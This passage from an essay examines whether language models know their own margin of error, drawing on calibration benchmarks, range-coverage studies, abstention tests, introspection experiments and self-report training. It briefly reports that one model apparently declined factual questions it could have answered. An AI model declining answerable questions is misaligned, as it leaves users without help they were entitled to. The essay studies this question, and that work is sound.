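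Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103 each. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the models scored worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

This score combines accuracy, calibration and ranking, but the results show that the best models' stated confidence was informative about individual questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% for every question, it would have scored 0.143. It did better than that, so it must have given higher figures to many of its correct answers. It could have done this mainly by noticing the type of question, giving high confidence to calculations and low confidence to questions about kiosks. That would be useful knowledge about its own limits, but only at the level of question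 types, not particular answers.

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types. On the unanswerable questions, high-performing models often stated 25% confidence although they guessed right much more often than that. Underconfidence is usually harmless, but it could lead a model or a person to set the bound on their margin of error too high.

A model's stated confidence can also depend on things that don't affect whether its answer is right. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), researchers asked models how confident they were in each of the four options to a question, one at a time. Only one option could be right, so the four figures should have totalled 100%. When the prompt presented each option as the user's answer, the average total was between 135% and 243%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. When it presented each option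 as the model's own answer, the average total was between 198% and 315%. Someone this overconfident about incompatible estimates of a tree's height would know little about the accuracy of their eyesight. Still, confidence figures that are much too high can be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so the models could still be good at ranking their answers by how likely they are to be right.

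### Stating a range

A range resembles a margin of error more than a percentage does, because it shows how far the truth could be from an estimate. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions about the near future, such as the size of the world's silver shortage in 2025. The models could search about 320,000 older news articles before answering. These quantities suit Williamson's argument fairly well, because the silver shortage could easily have been slightly larger, just as a tree could easily have been slightly taller.

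If the models had been well calibrated, 90% of their ranges would have contained the true value. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, at 79.1%. Grok 4 reached 76.4% and GPT-5.4 reached 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest, at 61.5%. All of them did much better than the people in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, but the questions were different.

The ranges were too narrow but still informative, because every model tended to give wider ones, relative to the size of the quantity, when its estimate was further from the truth. But the models did not widen them enough. Most models had coverage above 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10, but most had coverage below 65% when it was above 100,000, and several were below 50%.

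The width also depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt did not mention a probability, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 73.6% to 67.0%. In another test, three models gave wider ranges when the prompt asked for 95% instead of 90%, but their coverage fell further short of the target.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, October 2025) reports results on questions that call for a rough estimate, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. On average, ranges that were supposed to have a 99% chance of containing the answer contained it only about 65% of the time. For smaller and older models, coverage hardly changed with the requested probability. GPT-4o mini's coverage, for example, was 63% for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges.

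Epstein and colleagues then built ranges for GPT-4o mini from the probabilities it assigned to different answers, instead of asking it to state a range. These ranges contained the correct answer 85%, 89% and 90% of the time. So the network contained better information about its uncertainty than its stated ranges conveyed, as Agolli's distinctions allow.

The researchers also corrected the stated ranges, using a separate set of questions with known answers. They recorded how far each correct answer fell outside the model's range, found the distance that covered the required share of cases, such as 99%, and widened every new range by that distance at both ends. Coverage was then close to the target for all the models. Unlike the models' own ranges, the correction gives a single figure for a whole class of answers, and a user could put that figure in a prompt. But as with the test report on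 crowd counts, the model could derive Williamson's premise from the figure only by also using the argument from safety.

Wide ranges can also miss the true value. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models to predict ranges for how well various algorithms would perform. The ranges were 8 to 27 times wider than the algorithms' true confidence intervals, but they were often in the wrong place, and seven of the eight models had lower coverage than ranges chosen at random. Median coverage was 13.9% for the models and 36.5% for the random ranges.

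### Reading values from pictures

Cacioli's comparisons of quantities and the crowd counts of Farazi and colleagues show how finely some models discriminate. To find out whether a model foresees its errors in such tasks, researchers also need to ask it how confident it is. Sánchez (2026) did this with six models in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. The models had to read a value from a picture of a chart or table and, in two thirds of the cases, use that value in a further step. The quiz had 102 questions, made up of 34 basic questions in three versions each.

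In September 2026, the models' average confidence and accuracy were as follows:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% | 96.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.7% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated, but it made only three mistakes, and a model that stated 98% confidence every time would have looked just as well calibrated. Four of the others were underconfident. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly overconfident. It got 67.6% of the simple readings right, but 92.6% of the questions that required a further step. Poor visual perception should have made both kinds of question difficult, so many of its mistakes may have another cause, such as the format of its answers.

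The quiz was too easy to show much about limits of discrimination. Reading a labelled bar is more like reading a digital clock than judging a tree's height from a window. A better test would use quantities a model often gets slightly wrong, such as the number of people in a crowd or the time on an unmarked dial, and compare the size of its errors with the size it predicted.

### Admitting ignorance

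Some tests let a model decline to answer instead of asking it for a percentage. If it declines the questions it would have got wrong and answers the rest, it has predicted its errors well. The testing company Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026. The test asks factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining a question doesn't change the score.

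Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero when it first published the test in November 2025. The improvement since then is larger than the difference between these scores, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

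A model can improve its net score by answering more questions correctly or by declining more of those it would get wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score is 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon was less accurate but more selective. Its published figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and declined or partly answered about 37%. GPT-5.5 shows that a model can be accurate but poor at predicting its own errors. In a table from earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed it as the most accurate model, at 57%, but with a net score of only 20. It must have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered only about 6%.

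Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the October 2026 version, 4%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In an earlier table, which already included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026), the lowest rate listed was 1%, for the tiny MiniCPM5-1B. That model rarely guessed wrongly, but its low rate doesn't show whether it could tell which questions it would have got right.

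OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the company briefly changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% on launch day, then changed them back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told her that OpenAI's technical report on the model (its system card) gave hardly any details of the test and did not say how many questions it contained. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better knowledge and how much from greater caution.

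In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic compares the model with Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions, gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and had a slightly lower net score. Mythos 5 may therefore have been declining some questions it could have answered. Tests of this kind usually count a declined question as neither right nor wrong, so they don't detect excessive caution. To detect it, researchers would have to make the model answer the questions it had declined and check the results.

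### From single answers to a general bound

There is now strong evidence that language models, including many badly calibrated ones, can tell their less reliable answers from their better ones. This evidence comes from their forecasts, their ratings and the widths of the ranges they give. Like people's feelings of uncertainty, though, this ability does not provide a general bound on a model's errors.

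Williamson's argument needs a bound that holds in every case the reasoning passes through. As with people, overconfidence on average does not guarantee that a model's implied bound will do so. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most overconfident model in *ConfidenceBench*, was slightly underconfident on the unanswerable questions. A model could likewise give ranges that were too narrow for most crowds but too wide for a few. A bound taken from its typical range would then be false for those few crowds, so the model could not use it in every round.

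A model, like a person, can remedy this by choosing a bound far below its typical error. To test this, a researcher could ask a model to name a number of people too few for it to reliably notice if they were added to or removed from a crowd of several hundred, and then edit photographs by that number. Many models would probably pass by answering "one". The rewording that changed GPT-5.4's coverage by seven points would matter little to such a modest claim.

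A model would also have to use the bound, and the contracts experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would. GPT-4.1 was shown a record of its own failures and told to learn from them, but its forecasts barely changed. A bound stated in the prompt would be easier to apply than a lesson drawn from eight results. Still, a test of the known-margin premise should check both whether the model knows its bound and whether it can use it, by asking for the bound and then giving the model a problem it can solve only by reasoning from that bound.

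## Where models' self-assessments come from and whether training improves them

A model can rate its answers accurately without examining its own workings. It might give a low rating because the question looks like one that most models get wrong, much as the volunteers in the change-blindness study seem to have relied on what is hard for people in general. To find out what a rating depends on, researchers study a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes each piece of text. Each layer of the network computes its activations from the output of the layer before.

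### Tracing a confidence rating

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether the model's answer is right. It shows what information the activations contain, but the model may not use that information. To find out what the model uses, researchers alter the activations and see whether its output changes.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, did both with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a request to rate its confidence. They focused on two positions in the text, the line break just after the answer and the colon just before the rating. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on the later request. If altering those activations changes the rating, the model must have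 begun to evaluate the answer before reaching the request.

The researchers found how activations differ between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. When they shifted the activations at the line break in one direction or the other, the rating rose or fell accordingly. The effect peaked in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon, so the model seems to store an evaluation right after the answer and retrieve it later. The same intervention one position after the line break had no effect.

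The line break might have carried the content of the answer instead of an evaluation of it. To check, the researchers copied activations from a question the model was unsure about into one it was confident about. The model's rating fell, even though the question and answer had not changed. Copying between two confident cases did not produce this drop. In another test with a shorter prompt, they blocked information in other parts of the text from reaching the colon. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant position did, but blocking the line break changed about 21%.

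The stored evaluation also seems to reflect more than how readily the model produced its answer. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's words explained only 10% of the variation in the ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%.

So a confidence rating can depend on an internal state, as Lindsey's definition of introspection requires. But that state is an evaluation of a single answer, and the evaluation is often poor. Gemma's ratings, for example, had an AUROC of 0.71. Kumaran and colleagues also found information about correctness at positions where altering the activations made no difference. This fits Agolli's distinction between information a system contains and information it can use.

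### Injected concepts and familiar names

Lindsey tested whether models notice changes to their own activations. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded a model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about dust", then subtracted the average activations for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its network and asked whether it detected one. On some trials he added a word's pattern to the model's activations.

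A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word, and then identified the word. A model that mentioned the word first might have inferred the injection from its own odd output. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general tendency to agree as the explanation.

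In a more natural test, Lindsey asked models which word came to mind when they read a sentence, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether they had meant to say it, they usually called it an accident. If he had injected the pattern for "bread" while Opus 4.1 was reading the sentence, it was more likely to say the word was intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text of the conversation.

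Other researchers have repeated the detection result with open models, but they disagree about what it means. *Latent Introspection* (2026), for example, repeated it with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that the open models it tested detected that something had happened but made up what it was, with "apple" the most common wrong guess. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether a model that detects an injection represents its own state or only reacts to an irregularity and then reports it. A person might similarly notice that something was wrong with her eyes without knowing what. She would have a reason to be careful, but no estimate of how far off her judgements were.

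Training can make models much better at detecting injected concepts. In an experiment in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a small amount of training enabled a model to detect up to 95.5% of injections and identify 71.2% of concepts it had not met in training, without false alarms. The paper takes this as evidence that models have more introspective ability than they normally show. *Can LLMs Introspect?* objects that such training may instead install a new mechanism for one task.

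A model can also report correctly on its own knowledge without inspecting its states. In earlier work that Lindsey describes, he and his colleagues found that a model's mechanism for recognising whether it knows a person or thing appears to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about them. Suppose a model says it knows where a famous footballer was born because it recognises his name. It may be right without having checked whether it can retrieve the birthplace. By the safety condition, though, this would be knowledge only for the kinds of fact that the model usually knows about people whose names it recognises, since the same method might lead it to say falsely that it knew the footballer's shoe size.

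### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the privileged access hypothesis as the idea that a suitably prompted model can draw on internal information about itself that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour alone. The standard test is to train the model and a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. If the first model has privileged access, it should learn to predict its own behaviour better than the second model does.

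In two tests, a model was no better than another model at predicting whether its own answers would be correct. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from an exam question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the models could also see Llama's answers, Qwen predicted Llama's success better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the correct answers itself.

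Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied predictions about the causes of a model's behaviour. Gemma, for instance, misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They collected many such cases and trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did.

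Results on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, support the same conclusion. Song and colleagues designed a test in which a model judges whether it wrote a sentence at a high or low temperature, and other models judge the same sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that models predict their own temperature no better than that of other models.

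Two other papers report that models have an advantage in explaining themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe internal processes, and found that a model learned to explain its own processes better than other models learned to explain them, even when the other models were more capable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asked models to explain their answers, then had a separate model use the explanations to predict their behaviour in other cases. Its predictions improved more with a model's own explanation than with an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. This was true in every model family, including Gemma 3, whose models did not reason before answering and so had no private reasoning to draw on.

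The advantage in explaining internal processes may come from similarity. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* also found that models tended to be better at explaining other models that were more like them, and a model is most like itself. Similarly, a person might predict her twin's mistakes very well without access to her twin's mind.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found another reason for the mixed results. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. Across all questions, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so signs that one would fail were usually signs that the other would too. On questions that only one of the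 two models got right, a model's own activations were more informative about facts, though not about maths. The advantage was small; in a four-model version of the test, it was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC on one set of trivia questions.

This pattern makes sense if remembering a fact depends on what a particular model has learned, while a hard maths problem is hard for most models. Ashuach and colleagues did not test visual estimates, but I suspect counting a crowd is more like maths, since a crowded or blurred photograph is hard for any model to read. If so, a tester could learn a model's margin of error as well as the model could.

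That would not stop the model from knowing its margin, because the tie between Llama and Qwen suggests that it could learn as much from a record of its performance as the tester could. Introspection would matter more if something changed inside the network after the record ended, such as if an engineer stored the weights at lower precision. A model that could detect the effect on its own processing would have a reason to distrust the old estimate of its margin before anyone retested it.

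### Training a model to say whether it knows

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) tried to improve self-reports directly. They asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer, so the model could not base its report on an answer it had already given.

To train a model, they made many copies of it in each round, changed each copy's weights slightly at random, and moved the original's weights towards those of the copies that scored best. A copy earned one point for a correct answer and one for a correct report about whether it knew the answer. Rewarding only the reports would have let a model succeed by answering everything wrongly and always saying that it did not know.

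Counting correct reports can also be misleading at the evaluation stage. Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, and its reports matched its performance on 90.7% of them. It would have done better by saying "yes" every time. The researchers therefore used a version of d′ that compares how often a model says "yes" to questions it gets right (H) with how often it says "yes" to questions it gets wrong (F):

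d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so d′ is 0 when the two rates are equal. The published figures imply that before training, Qwen2.5 3B output "yes" for about 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong, for a d′ of 0.29. After training, the rates were about 71% and 31%, for a d′ of 1.02.

| Model | d′ before | d′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
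|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% |

These small models became about as good at this as GPT 5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), which answered far more of the questions correctly. The training also changed the ability the models were reporting on. Park and colleagues say they rewarded correct answers only enough to preserve existing knowledge, but Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy rose by more than 15 points, so anyone relying on its old record would have underestimated it. The improvement in its reports is still real, because the researchers compared those reports with the trained model's own answers.

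The training carried over to a prompt that it had not included, which told the models to answer a question or say "I don't know". Qwen2.5 3B chose correctly between the two in 78.1% of cases after training, up from 59.9% before.

In a harder test, they taught Qwen2.5 1.5B facts about invented events, so that it could not rely on having seen the names before. They then gave it the self-report training, using only ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, and they conclude that it was drawing on its internal states. But the share of reports that matched its performance fell from 53.9% to 49.0%. The model answered 51.1% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 48.9% by always reporting that it did not know. With a positive d′, a score this close to 48.9% means that it must have answered "no" nearly every time. It was right more often on the few questions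 where it answered "yes" than on the rest, but for every thousand questions, it reported not knowing hundreds of answers that it could give.

### Training a model to pass on what it cannot solve

Yang and colleagues, whose models chose between solving a problem and passing it on, focused more on how training affects a model's other abilities. They based the training labels on the untrained model's five attempts at each problem. A maths problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three did.

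They compared two ways of training on these labels. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce the label, either alone or after a written explanation. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own explanation and made a choice, which earned +1 if it matched the label and −1 otherwise. They then retested each trained model's problem-solving to judge its choices against its current ability.

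After supervised training on labels alone, the models kept on average only 33.7% of their original performance in maths and 19.9% in science. With explanations, the averages were between 82.6% and 90.5%. As training on labels continued, one Qwen3 model got worse at solving the science questions but matched the old labels more closely, so it was learning to describe its earlier abilities more accurately.

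After reinforcement learning, average performance was 100.8% of the original in maths and 102.0% in science. A similar average could hide gains on some problems and losses on others, so the researchers also compared results problem by problem. The label changed for 4.5% of problems, compared with about 5.4% expected from retesting an unchanged model.

Reinforcement learning also improved the models' choices in most cases. The researchers scored these from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to problems the model could and could not solve. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 0.51 to 0.80 in maths and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science. Training a separate probe to make the choices worked less well, though it avoids any damage to the model's abilities because it leaves the model unchanged. In a comparison on maths with two Qwen3 models, probes scored 0.70 and 0.71, against 0.84 and 0.85 for reinforcement learning.

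The skill transferred unevenly to other subjects. Qwen3-4B scored 0.78 in maths after training on science, almost as high as after training on maths, but only 0.51 in science after training on maths. On Python programming problems, which were not part of the training, the best scores for the two models tested rose from 0.36 to 0.64 and from 0.41 to 0.63. But the trained models still chose to attempt 83% to 92% of these problems, although single attempts succeeded on only 57% to 68%.

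To test whether the models had only learned which problems are hard for language models in general, Yang and colleagues compared the choices on programming problems with the success rates of an unrelated model, OLMoE. The choices followed each model's own success rate much more closely than OLMoE's. This shows that the models had learned something about themselves in particular, but it does not establish privileged access, because the researchers did not train another model on the same labels. Such learning may not carry over even to another model from the same family. When the researchers used Qwen3-8B's learned choices for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share of maths problems attempted was 11 percentage points higher than the share the smaller model could solve. With choices trained for the smaller model, the difference was 0.3 points.

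Training for an unrelated purpose can also make a model's self-assessment out of date. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained models to produce random numbers with requested probabilities. "Calibration" here means matching those probabilities, not having accurate confidence in answers. The training sometimes made the models worse at arithmetic, so a model that had known its arithmetic error rate could have been left with a false belief about it.

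### Would a learned margin survive a change?

Park and colleagues and Yang and colleagues trained models to sort questions into those they could answer and those they couldn't, but neither group taught a model a margin of error. A developer could adapt the method of Yang and colleagues to do so. The developer would have a model count people in many edited photographs, find a difference too small for the model to notice reliably, and train it to state a bound no larger than that. The labels would come from the model's own attempts, so a correct bound would not be correct by luck.

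The model would be more likely to know its bound in new situations if the bound were cautious. In the tests on invented facts and programming problems, the trained models could still tell when they were more likely to succeed, but they said "yes" far too rarely in one case and apparently too often in the other. Xiao and colleagues found that their predictors worked well for new models but less well for new sets of questions. A predictor needed results from 5% of a new set to be as accurate and well calibrated as one trained on that set. So if a model learned from street-level photographs that it could not detect a difference of 20 people, it might not know that the same was true of aerial ones. A bound of one person would be much more likely to hold for both.

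Retraining is less likely to falsify a lower bound on a model's margin of error than a stated error rate, because the error rate becomes false if the model gets noticeably better or worse, while the bound becomes false only if the model gets better. The models that lost most of their problem-solving ability under supervised training would still meet any earlier lower bounds on their errors. Improvements like Qwen2.5 3B's 15-point gain could make a bound false, but one set well below the model's actual margin would survive many of them. By the safety condition, a model could go on knowing such a bound through several rounds of retraining, even if nobody had updated its record. It would lose this knowledge if it learned to count crowds exactly, because it would then have no margin of error.
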